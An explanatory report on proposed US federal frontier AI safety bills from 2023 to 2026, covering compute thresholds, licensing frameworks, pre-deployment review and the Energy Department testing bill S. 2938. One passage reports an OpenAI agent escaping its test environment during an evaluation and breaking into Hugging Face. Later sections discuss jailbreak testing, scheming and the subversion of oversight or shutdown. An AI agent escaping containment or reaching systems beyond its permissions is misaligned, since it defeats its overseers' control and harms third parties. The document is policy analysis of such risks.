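# Safeguards in proposed US federal frontier AI bills, 2023 to 2026

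## What is a federal frontier AI bill, and how far did each one get?

A federal frontier AI bill is a proposed act of the US Congress that would put safety duties on companies building the most capable AI models. Members of both parties proposed about a dozen between September 2023 and December 2026. Some would have required developers to get a government permit, or to submit a model for federal testing before release. Others would have required outside audits, a working off switch or a legal duty to prevent harm, and one would have banned a class of AI. Congress enacted none of them. On 4 December 2026, AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into final legislation.

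### The vocabulary of the bills

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge of capability, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Companies need to be able to tell whether a law covers them, so most of the bills set a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The most common threshold is 10^26 operations. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large model that can serve many different tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later substantial modifications. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) uses the same threshold.

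One of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common processor for AI training, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. A hundred thousand of them running at full speed would need 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs would take longer because they get well below the chips' full speed. Few organizations can pay for a run that large. A compute threshold appeals to drafters because a developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts. But compute doesn't measure what a model can do, so a developer with a more efficient method could build something dangerous below the threshold.

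Training produces a long list of numbers called the model weights. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft*, from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines an AI model as its weights, the values that fix a mathematical function from input data to output predictions. The weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. This is why several proposals treat the theft of weights as a safety problem as well as a commercial one. It also means that a developer who posts the weights for public download cannot retract them.

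Deployment means making a model available outside the company that built it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act defines it as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", and includes open-source release. Internal use is everything else the developer does with the model, such as testing it, having it write the company's code, or using it to help build the next model.

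An incident in the summer of 2026 showed why it matters whether a bill's duties begin before a model is deployed. An OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped from a closed test environment during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the agent was running on two OpenAI models, one of them an unreleased internal prototype. A duty that begins at deployment would begin too late for that prototype. The proposals differ on this point. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's internal use of a model as well as its deployment, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

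Most of these proposals target catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act*, in the text from the Office of Rep. Trahan, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The definition excludes everyday harms such as those from a biased hiring tool or a defamatory chatbot.

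### From a list of principles to a law

Several of these proposals were never bills, although press coverage tends to call them all that. In congressional usage, a framework is a list of principles. Sponsors use it to tell colleagues and industry what they would like a law to do, and it contains no legal text to vote on. The word has a second meaning in the bills themselves, where a "frontier AI framework" is a developer's own written protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

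A discussion draft is closer to a bill. It has sections, definitions and penalties like a bill, but its sponsors publish it for comment before introducing a bill, so it has no bill number and no assigned committee. The Great American AI Act was a 269-page discussion draft. Sponsors may also announce a bill weeks before they file it, or publish a summary before the text is public.

A proposal enters the legislative process only when a member introduces it. It then receives a number, with the prefix H.R. in the House and S. in the Senate, and goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject, a step called referral. Referral is close to automatic, so it shows very little about a bill's support. For example, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation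 the same day.

The committee chair decides whether to hold a hearing, where witnesses testify, and whether to hold a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. If the committee approves a bill, the chamber's leadership decides whether it comes to the floor. The House passes bills by simple majority, but most legislation in the Senate needs 60 of 100 votes. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) gives this threshold as the reason AI bills need sponsors from both parties. The second chamber must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto.

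All of this has to happen within one Congress, which lasts two years. A bill that has not become law by then dies, however far it has come, and its sponsors must reintroduce it under a new number and start again from referral. For frontier AI bills, the relevant Congresses are the 118th, which ended on 3 January 2025, and the 119th, which ends on 3 January 2027. Departing members can still vote in the "lame duck" session between the November 2026 election and the end of the 119th Congress. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants his bill to pass in that session (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

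### The proposals in date order

The table lists proposals from members of Congress that would require frontier developers to take safety measures. It leaves out bills on chip exports, deepfakes and general liability for AI harms. It also leaves out guidance-only measures such as the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines on managing AI agents. Letters after the names show party (Republican, Democrat or independent).

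| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Form | Furthest stage reached | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act | Blumenthal (D), Hawley (R) | September 2023 | Framework | Published | Licenses for building advanced models |
| Framework for Mitigating Extreme AI Risks | Romney (R), Reed (D), Moran (R), King (I) | April 2024 | Framework | Published; a bill followed | Federal oversight of extreme risks |
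| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616) | Romney (R), Reed (D) and others | December 2024 | Senate bill | Referred to committee; died January 2025 | Federal review before model deployment |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | 29 September 2025 | Senate bill | Referred to Commerce Committee | Mandatory Energy Department model testing |
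| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | 4 June 2026 | Discussion draft | Split into separate bills | Audits, reporting and state preemption |
| Secure AI Development Act (S. 5061) | Warner (D) | 21 July 2026 | Senate bill | Introduced | Frontier model testing before deployment |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | 23 July 2026 | House bill | Referred to two committees | Risk plans, audits, incident reports |
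| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | 23 July 2026 | House bill | In Homeland Security Committee, 26 November | Shutdown capability and shutdown orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | September 2026 | Bill in both chambers | Introduced | Superintelligence ban and development pause |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar proposal | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | September 2026 | Draft in negotiation | Under negotiation in mid-September | Duty of care for developers |
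| Cantwell framework | Cantwell (D) | By 18 November 2026 | Framework | Published | Prompt reporting of safety incidents |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna (D) | By 18 November 2026 | Planned bill | Not introduced by 18 November | Self-improvement ban until guardrails exist |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Trahan (D) | 19 November 2026 | Section-by-section summary | No bill text by 26 November | Wider incident reporting and audits |

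(The two Morans are different people: Jerry Moran is a senator from Kansas, and Nathaniel Moran a representative from Texas. "State preemption" is the displacement of state AI laws by a federal one, and "self-improvement" refers to AI systems that help build more capable successors.)

None of the introduced bills in the table is known to have reached a committee vote. The oldest one still pending, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the least clear history. Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, gives the 2025 referral to the Commerce Committee as the latest action. The Lobby News, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, lists hearings before a different committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, but the bill's own text shows no referral there. The two entries conflict, but this matters less because a hearing is not a vote.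 Solender reported that in September 2026, nearly a year after the bill's introduction, Hawley and his co-sponsor Richard Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders to schedule a vote.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Besides frontier safety, it covered research funding, classroom curriculum, workforce programs and much else. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, they then split it up so that each piece could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The frontier safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced on 23 July and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Crowell & Moring mistakenly date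 the introduction to June, when the wider draft was released.

The companion bills have moved faster than the FRONTIER Act, the bill on frontier safety. Saxena reports that those sent to the House Science Committee cleared it in the summer, though none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte was then hoping for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined package ready for a floor vote in December. By the end of November, Trahan was rewriting the bill instead. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to her changes. Her office published a summary of the new version on 19 November, but the July text remains the only one formally before Congress.

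Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan for a superintelligence ban on 3 September. In the middle of that month, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* still listed it among bills that nobody had formally introduced. Crowell & Moring wrote on 18 November that it had been introduced in both houses before the end of September. The later account is probably right, but it gives no bill number and is the only source for the table's entry.

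The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar proposal is the hardest to classify, because what the public knows of it comes from unnamed aides and lobbyists. It would have created a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, with no fixed list of those steps. Reuters reported on 11 September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that all of it was still under negotiation, and described it similarly a few days later in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Its sponsors are unusually influential, though, since John Thune is the Senate majority leader and Ted Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee.

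WLRN traces those talks to the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced in November 2023. That bill covered AI in consequential uses such as lending, hiring and critical infrastructure, regardless of model size, so it is not a frontier bill in the sense used here. But it got further than any bill in the table. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, and it expired in January 2025 without a floor vote.

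In late November, Lieu was drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had released an outline of another, according to Lau and colleagues. Two members-elect, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan and Scott Wiener of California, had also published AI safety agendas. Action on these proposals will almost certainly fall to the 120th Congress, which opens in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau and colleagues put the new Senate at 56 to 44, which leaves the majority four votes short of sixty.

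## What would the licensing proposals of 2023 and 2024 have required?

A licensing law requires a company to get a government permit before it builds or releases a covered AI model. Congress's first proposals on frontier AI took this form. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, published a licensing framework in September 2023. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a narrower one in April 2024. When Romney's group turned its framework into a bill that December, it dropped the licence and would instead have let a new federal office block a model's release.

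### The Hawley–Blumenthal framework

The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. A facial recognition model can be small and cheap to train, so the requirement would have applied well beyond frontier models. The framework is roughly 500 words long, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces it in full.

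To get a licence, a developer would have had to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance (controls on the data a model learns from) and reporting of adverse incidents. The body could have audited any company seeking a licence, and it might have shared enforcement with state attorneys general. The senators also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to prevent the industry from capturing its regulator.

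Beyond licensing, the framework would have let people sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, civil rights violations and other harms. Congress would have clarified that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. Developers would have had to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and the oversight body would have kept a public database that included serious incidents. Export controls and sanctions would have limited the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.

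The framework left out most of what a company would need to know to comply. It had no compute threshold, no named agency, no test and no penalty for operating without a licence. It also didn't make clear whether a developer would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it, or whether one licence would cover all of a company's models. Frameworks are usually vague, but these details determine how strict a licensing law is. Most well-organized companies will get a licence if it only requires them to have a testing program, whereas a licence that requires the model to pass a test lets the regulator keep a product off the market. The framework's conditions all concerned programs that the developer maintains, which suggests the less strict version, but the senators never settled the point.

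Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a blog by the law firm Covington. He and Hawley never introduced the framework as a bill. Their 2025 bill on frontier models relied on federal testing.

### The Romney group's framework and bill

Romney, a Utah Republican, wrote his framework with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King. The Office of Senator Jack Reed called it the first in Congress to address only extreme risks from advanced AI, and stressed that it covered only models not yet built (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). The senators sent it as a letter to the leaders of the Senate's AI working group and invited public comments until 17 May 2024. AGORA's archive entry with the text, *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), wrongly labels it as enacted,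 since a letter between senators has no legal force.

Maggie Hassan joined the four senators in sponsoring the bill that followed, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). Its text is far more specific than either framework.

**Risks.** The April framework covered biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats, and the bill added radiological ones, such as a bomb that spreads radioactive material. Under the bill, the new office could not require developers to test for anything else. Both texts therefore covered people misusing a model but not developers losing control of one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extreme risks from AI, had objected to this gap during the comment period. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) warned that autonomous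 systems could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning users. The bill's only provision for such concerns would have required the office to send Congress a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks" at least every two years.

**Before and during training.** Under the framework, a developer would have had to notify the oversight body before it started training a frontier model. The bill dropped this notice but kept two duties that would have applied as soon as a developer took steps to begin a covered training run. The developer would have had to follow federal standards for red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its flaws) and other ways of reducing the listed risks during training, including in the selection of training data. It would also have had to follow cybersecurity standards that protect the model weights from theft. Developers would have had to report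 to the office on both duties. Without advance notice of training, though, the office might not have heard of a particular model until its developer was ready to release it.

**Before release.** The framework called for an evaluation and then a licence, which came in tiers. A developer could have released a low-risk model openly, for anyone to download. For a riskier model, the licence might have allowed only limited public use or access for vetted customers. The bill replaced all of this with the following procedure:

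1. Within a year of enactment, the office designs a standard evaluation. It measures how far a model raises the listed risks above a baseline.
2. The developer runs the evaluation itself, then sends the office the results and written notice that it wants to deploy the model.
3. The under secretary who heads the office decides whether to open a review. Nothing obliges the office to review a first application.
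4. If there is a review, the office has 90 days from accepting the notice to complete it. It assesses the results against a standard rubric, and it can demand further material from the developer.
5. The under secretary may prohibit deployment if the model poses insufficiently mitigated risks to national security. The office must tell the developer within five days of finishing the review, and must explain a prohibition.
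6. The developer can demand a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a 90-day limit.

The baseline in the first step is a person's ability to create a threat without access to any covered frontier model. A chatbot that repeats instructions anyone could find in a textbook adds no risk and should pass. The baseline would also have included help from smaller AI models, those below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. As these models improved, a frontier model would have had to be more dangerous to fail.

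FedScoop (2024) fairly described the evaluation as a take-home test. Under the text, developers would have taken it before deployment, not before development as FedScoop reported, so a company could have used an untested model internally for any length of time.

Replacing the licence with a review changed what would happen if the regulator did nothing. A licensing rule keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, whereas the bill would have allowed a release unless the office chose to review the model and then prohibited it. The bill did not clearly require developers to wait out the 90 days, although the Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. A late prohibition would still have worked for a model that a company runs on its own servers, because the company could withdraw access, but not for a model whose weights were already public.

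The framework had listed four options for who would oversee AI: the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, a new agency, or an interagency body like the committee that reviews foreign investments in US companies for security risks. The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office within Commerce. Its head would have needed Senate confirmation and a background in national security. Eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, would each have had to lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could have hired up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would have helped it compete with AI companies for staff. The bill would have authorized $50 million, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

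Companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power would have had to follow know-your-customer rules, like those for banks, when dealing with foreign customers. They would have had to record each customer's name, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it), its internet address where relevant, and where it would use the product. They would also have had to identify and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security. Owners of the largest data centers would have had to tell the office where each facility was and who owned it. The cutoff was a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips.

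**Penalties.** Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could have gone to prison for up to ten years. The office could have fined a company up to $1 million a day for any breach of the act or its regulations. The Attorney General could also have asked a federal court to enforce the act.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended and Romney retired, so it had no realistic chance of a vote.

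### Self-certification in the Thune–Klobuchar bill

John Thune and Amy Klobuchar had already proposed regulating AI without licences in their Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023) contains the original text. The bill placed most duties on the organization using an AI system. It mainly required the developer of the underlying model to pass on information, such as the model's size, training data and known risks.

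The lighter duties applied to "high-impact" systems, those that make decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. An organization would have had to send the Commerce Department a transparency report before deploying one, and every year afterwards. The heavier duties applied to "critical-impact" systems, those used for critical infrastructure, criminal justice or collecting biometric data without consent. A system in either category also had to pose a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights. A general-purpose chatbot would have been covered only if somebody used it for one of these purposes.

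An organization deploying a critical-impact system would have had to assess the system's risks at least 30 days before making it public, and at least every two years after that. It would have had 90 days after completing each assessment to send a report to the Department of Commerce, so an organization that finished its first assessment on the last permitted day could have reported 60 days after release. The bill would also have barred the Secretary of Commerce from blocking a release on the basis of that report.

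The department would also have issued testing standards with the help of an advisory committee, and each organization would have certified that its own critical-impact systems met them. An organization would have been barred from issuing a certificate if reasonable care would have shown it to be materially false. The maximum fine would have been $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, whichever was greater. The Secretary could have stopped an organization from deploying a critical-impact system only for an intentional violation.

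The sponsors argued that self-certification would create fewer federal bottlenecks than licensing and leave more room for innovation, according to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High Impact AI* (2023). This may help explain why the bill got through committee when the licensing proposals never reached a vote, although its sponsors also sat on that committee. The committee's rewrite, which the U.S. Congress published in December 2024, changed the heading "self-certification" to "certification", but organizations would still have certified themselves. The rewrite also added a power for the Secretary to investigate possible violations. Bill Sponsor's *Artificial Intelligence Research Innovation and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) shows that the committee reported the bill to the Senate on 18 December 2024, more than four months after approving it.

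### The Center for AI Policy's permits

The most demanding licensing scheme of the period came from outside Congress. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a complete model bill on 9 April 2024, a week before the Romney framework. *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration with powers over permits, hardware monitoring and emergencies.

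Zvi Mowshowitz's *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024) goes through the draft clause by clause. The draft sorted AI systems into four tiers of concern. Systems trained with less than 10^24 operations would have started in the lowest tier and faced no restrictions. Above that level, a developer would have had to register its training plan in advance and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer would have had to stop training and report it. The system would then have moved into the "high-concern" tier, which also included any system with capabilities at or very near the frontier.

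A high-concern system would have needed four permits. The hardware permit covered a specific collection of chips, and the training permit covered a specific system with the features its developer had declared. A third permit allowed a person to possess one particular set of weights. The deployment permit covered the final model and a defined group of users. A substantial change to any of these would have required a new application. Developers of specialized tools, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could have used a form of less than two pages, and existing systems would have been exempt.

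The agency would have scored each application. For training, it would have considered whether the developer could predict the system's capabilities, what the developer would do if those predictions failed, and how it would stop the system from escaping during training. For deployment, the agency would have looked for evidence that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend, and asked whether it could survive or replicate on its own. These criteria addressed the loss-of-control risks that the Romney group left out. The agency could also have required outside audits and liability insurance. Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the group that proposed the agency, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that its emergency powers would have lapsed after two months without presidential approval.

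The group invited congressional offices to adopt all or part of the text, but no member introduced it. *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a Politico report from the week of publication saying that the draft had no congressional sponsors.

### The argument over licensing

Supporters of licensing often compare AI with drugs and nuclear power. A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and nobody can operate a commercial reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In both industries, a mistake can kill people before a court can act, and the company knows far more about its product than the public does. The comparison fits frontier models fairly well on these points, especially if their weights are public. When Green-Lowe announced the model bill,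 he also argued that private companies do not have enough incentive of their own to address the risk fully.

Some of the industry supported licensing in 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Blumenthal's subcommittee for a licensing agency in May. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* (2023) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the Hawley–Blumenthal framework a "strong and positive" step at the subcommittee's hearing on it on 12 September. Smith compared safety brakes for AI with household circuit breakers. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that companies should not release models before they are safe, but he dismissed uncontrollable artificial general intelligence as science fiction.

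Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, went further than the hearing's other witnesses. He warned Congress against "half-measures" such as audits, assessments and certifications, which he said give lawmakers the illusion of having done enough. He argued that these guardrails do not address whether a particular AI system should exist at all. His testimony supports giving a regulator the power to refuse permission. It also counts against the Hawley–Blumenthal framework as written, because the framework's licence conditions were largely the kind of procedures he thought inadequate on their own.

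One objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that already dominate the market. An application takes money and time, and a large company can spare both more easily than a new one. Support for licensing from Microsoft and OpenAI did not ease this suspicion. Mowshowitz, who was sympathetic to much of the Center for AI Policy draft, objected to a provision under which the agency would have scored applicants partly on their resources and reputation. The agency could have rejected a newcomer, or a company that had annoyed the government, even if its safety plan was sound.

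Supporters can reply that a high compute threshold exempts nearly every startup, and that the draft provided fee exemptions and support for small businesses. These measures answer the worry about small companies, but they do much less for a well-funded newcomer trying to reach the frontier, the kind of competitor incumbents have most reason to fear. The Romney group's bill handled this better, because the office would have judged a model against a standard rubric and had to explain any refusal.

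Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the same draft a system of prior restraint, the legal term for a government ban on speech before publication. Mowshowitz replied that libertarian critics say this about almost every proposal, but conceded that their criticisms often point to real problems. His reply does not settle whether the draft is constitutional, which depends on how far the First Amendment protects the release of a model. No court has had to decide whether any of these proposals would survive a challenge, because none became law.

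Licensing is also hard to reconcile with open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Center for AI Policy draft would have scored a developer on its plan to monitor a deployed system and shut it down if necessary, which a developer can't do once it has published the weights. Under the Romney group's bill, the office would have judged whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, but users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. The bill doesn't specify whether the office should judge the model as released or as a user might alter it, which could decide the outcome for a capable open model.

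The reply is that evaluation before release matters most for open models, because their release cannot be undone. The tiered licence in the April framework showed one way to limit the damage to open development, by allowing open release when the evaluation found little risk. That seems a reasonable compromise for models that add little to what people can already do. It would still have blocked the release of the most capable open models if they failed the evaluation, a serious drawback for people who consider those models safe or value them as a check on the largest companies.

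The hardest problem was that nobody had agreed on a test for AI models. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and its developer may not know everything it can do. By contrast, a drug trial measures a defined effect in patients with a defined condition, and reactor designers work to established engineering standards. The director of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need an agency to license AI software. But in its response to the Hawley–Blumenthal framework, CSET pointed out that to license developers appropriately, the government must define the safety, responsibility and harms it wants them to address.

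The Romney group's bill limited the evaluation to five categories of danger. Evaluators can at least try to measure whether a model makes it easier to build a biological weapon, for example, and the bill gave the office a baseline for comparison and a year to design the test. But a model could pass while posing other dangers. The Center for AI Policy instead wanted its proposed agency to write the criteria and update them every year. Mowshowitz thought developers could game fixed technical rules, but that an agency with wide discretion could favor insiders. He was uneasy about how much discretion the Center's draft allowed and wanted more of its scoring factors turned into hard requirements.

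Some advocates continued to ask for licences. After the Senate's AI working group left legislation to the committees, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, recommended pre-deployment assessment, auditing and licensing for the most advanced systems. But most lawmakers moved towards rules that do not need an agreed safety test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of a consensus around safety frameworks that developers write, publish and implement themselves. Under such a law, a company can release a model without waiting for the government to decide that it is safe enough.

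## What would the Department of Energy evaluation program proposed in 2025 have required?

In September 2025, two years after publishing their licensing framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which would have the Department of Energy test the most capable models. A developer would have to take part in the testing program before releasing a model, but the bill sets no safety standard for the model to meet and gives the department no power to refuse a release because of a bad result. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test data for deciding on permanent rules later.

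### The developer's duties

The bill would put two duties on the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The developer must participate in the program, and it must give the Secretary of Energy, on request, any materials that the program needs. These may include:

- the system's underlying code
- its training data
- its weights
- the "interface engine or other implementation" (probably a slip for "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model)
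- detailed information about its training and architecture.

The definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run" of a covered system for commercial use. The duties would therefore begin before the model exists, and the department could request the weights of a partially trained model or of one the company was using only internally.

A separate clause bans anyone from deploying a covered system unless they comply with both duties. Anyone who breaches a duty or the ban "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation". There is no maximum, so a year-long violation would cost at least $365 million. The Romney group's bill had made the same sum the maximum. A company that refused to take part would face the fine even if it released nothing. The text does not specify who would impose the fine, and it makes no exception for honest mistakes.

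The bill has no separate effective date, so developers' duties would start on the day of enactment, but the department would have 90 days to set up the program. Read literally, the bill would bar developers from releasing a covered model until there was a program to take part in, which is probably a drafting mistake.

### Taking part without passing

Under the bill, a developer that joined the program and gave the department everything it requested could release its model the day after testers found that the model gives useful help with making a nerve agent. The department would have to describe the risk in a formal report to the developer and could recommend ways to reduce it, but the developer would already have met the bill's requirements.

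Some press accounts misdescribed the bill's requirements. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that a model could not reach consumers until it met "the bill's required safety criteria", and described the fine as a penalty for operating without "government clearance". The bill contains no such criteria and no clearance procedure. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* reported that developers would have to show that their product complied with the program, but the bill requires the developer to comply. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* correctly reported that developers would have to submit information and could not deploy until they met the program's requirements.

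The bill's text does not say that the government would test every model before release, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described it that way and the sponsors may well have wanted it. The bill requires the program to "offer" testing, but does not require developers to announce a planned release or wait for the results. It also never defines participation or otherwise settles when a company has complied. A company could argue that joining the program and answering every request is enough, while the department could argue that nobody has participated until the tests are finished.

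The same vagueness could also hurt developers. An official who wanted to delay a release could keep requesting materials, and a developer that had not supplied them would face both the ban and the daily fine. The requests would have to be necessary for the program, but the bill sets no deadline for the department to be satisfied. The Romney group proposed an explicit power to prohibit a model, with a deadline and a duty to explain. S. 2938 omits that power, but officials could still block a model informally, without either constraint.

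Unlike licensing, a program that requires only participation doesn't need an agreed passing standard, so the department could start testing models before anyone set one. The drawback is that the government might learn that a model is dangerous and have no power under the bill to keep it off the market. A developer that ignored such a finding would risk its reputation and perhaps lawsuits, but much of the testing would be classified, so customers and plaintiffs might never see the results.

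### What the program would do

The bill gives the program eight activities:

1. Offer standardized, classified testing to collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident".
2. Use testing methods at least as strong as real-world jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The red teams must have expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers.
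3. Where feasible, arrange classified assessments by independent third parties, and blind evaluations of models.
4. Give each participant a formal report on the risks and safety measures evaluated.
5. Develop recommended containment protocols, contingency plans and ways to reduce the risks found.
6. Supply evidence for future standards, guidelines and regulation.
7. Help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.
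8. Develop options for government oversight if superintelligence seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

The program could recommend a containment protocol but not require one. The nationalization clause also calls only for options and gives the department no power to take over a company.

Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight. If the program took its full 90 days to set up, that would leave about nine months for testing. The plan would have to analyze the test results, including any signs of self-replication or of systems automating AI development. It would also have to recommend standards, certification procedures and "licensing requirements", so the license that Hawley and Blumenthal wanted in 2023 could return as a second stage. The plan would also have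 to include proposals for automated, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and for keeping the rules up to date as training methods became more efficient. Finally, it would have to address whether oversight needed a new agency or more money.

The Secretary would update the plan at least once a year, but no part of it would take effect unless Congress passed another law. The program would end seven years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The bill sets no separate end date for developers' duties, but they would presumably lapse once there was no program to join.

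In his office's announcement, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), Sen. Josh Hawley promised that testing would better inform both Congress and the American people. The bill requires reports to developers and plans for Congress but doesn't require either to be published, so it does more to inform Congress than the public.

### How broad are the definitions?

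The program would measure the likelihood of adverse AI incidents. The bill's list of such incidents covers loss-of-control scenarios, scheming behavior, threats to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, and a risk of weaponization by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another adversary of the US government. It also covers "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", and attempts to bring about anything on the list.

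The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is broad enough to cover minor errors. It includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", wording that fits a chatbot that writes 140 words when its operator asked for 100, or a coding assistant that edits the wrong file. It also covers a system that deviates from its operators' rules, works beyond its intended scope, pursues goals they did not intend, changes its safety constraints without authorization, or subverts oversight or shutdown. Only the last part of the definition, a catch-all for unpredictable behavior, requires harm to humanity.

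Read literally, the bill's definition of a loss-of-control incident would make the measurement uninformative. If a model departs from its instructions in one task out of every thousand, the chance of at least one "incident" in 10,000 independent tasks is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Nearly every model would have a probability close to 100%. To learn anything useful, the testers would have to grade incidents by severity, and the bill provides no scale for doing so. An official or a court could reasonably read the list more narrowly, since "loss of control" and "incident" both suggest something serious, but the text doesn't require that reading.

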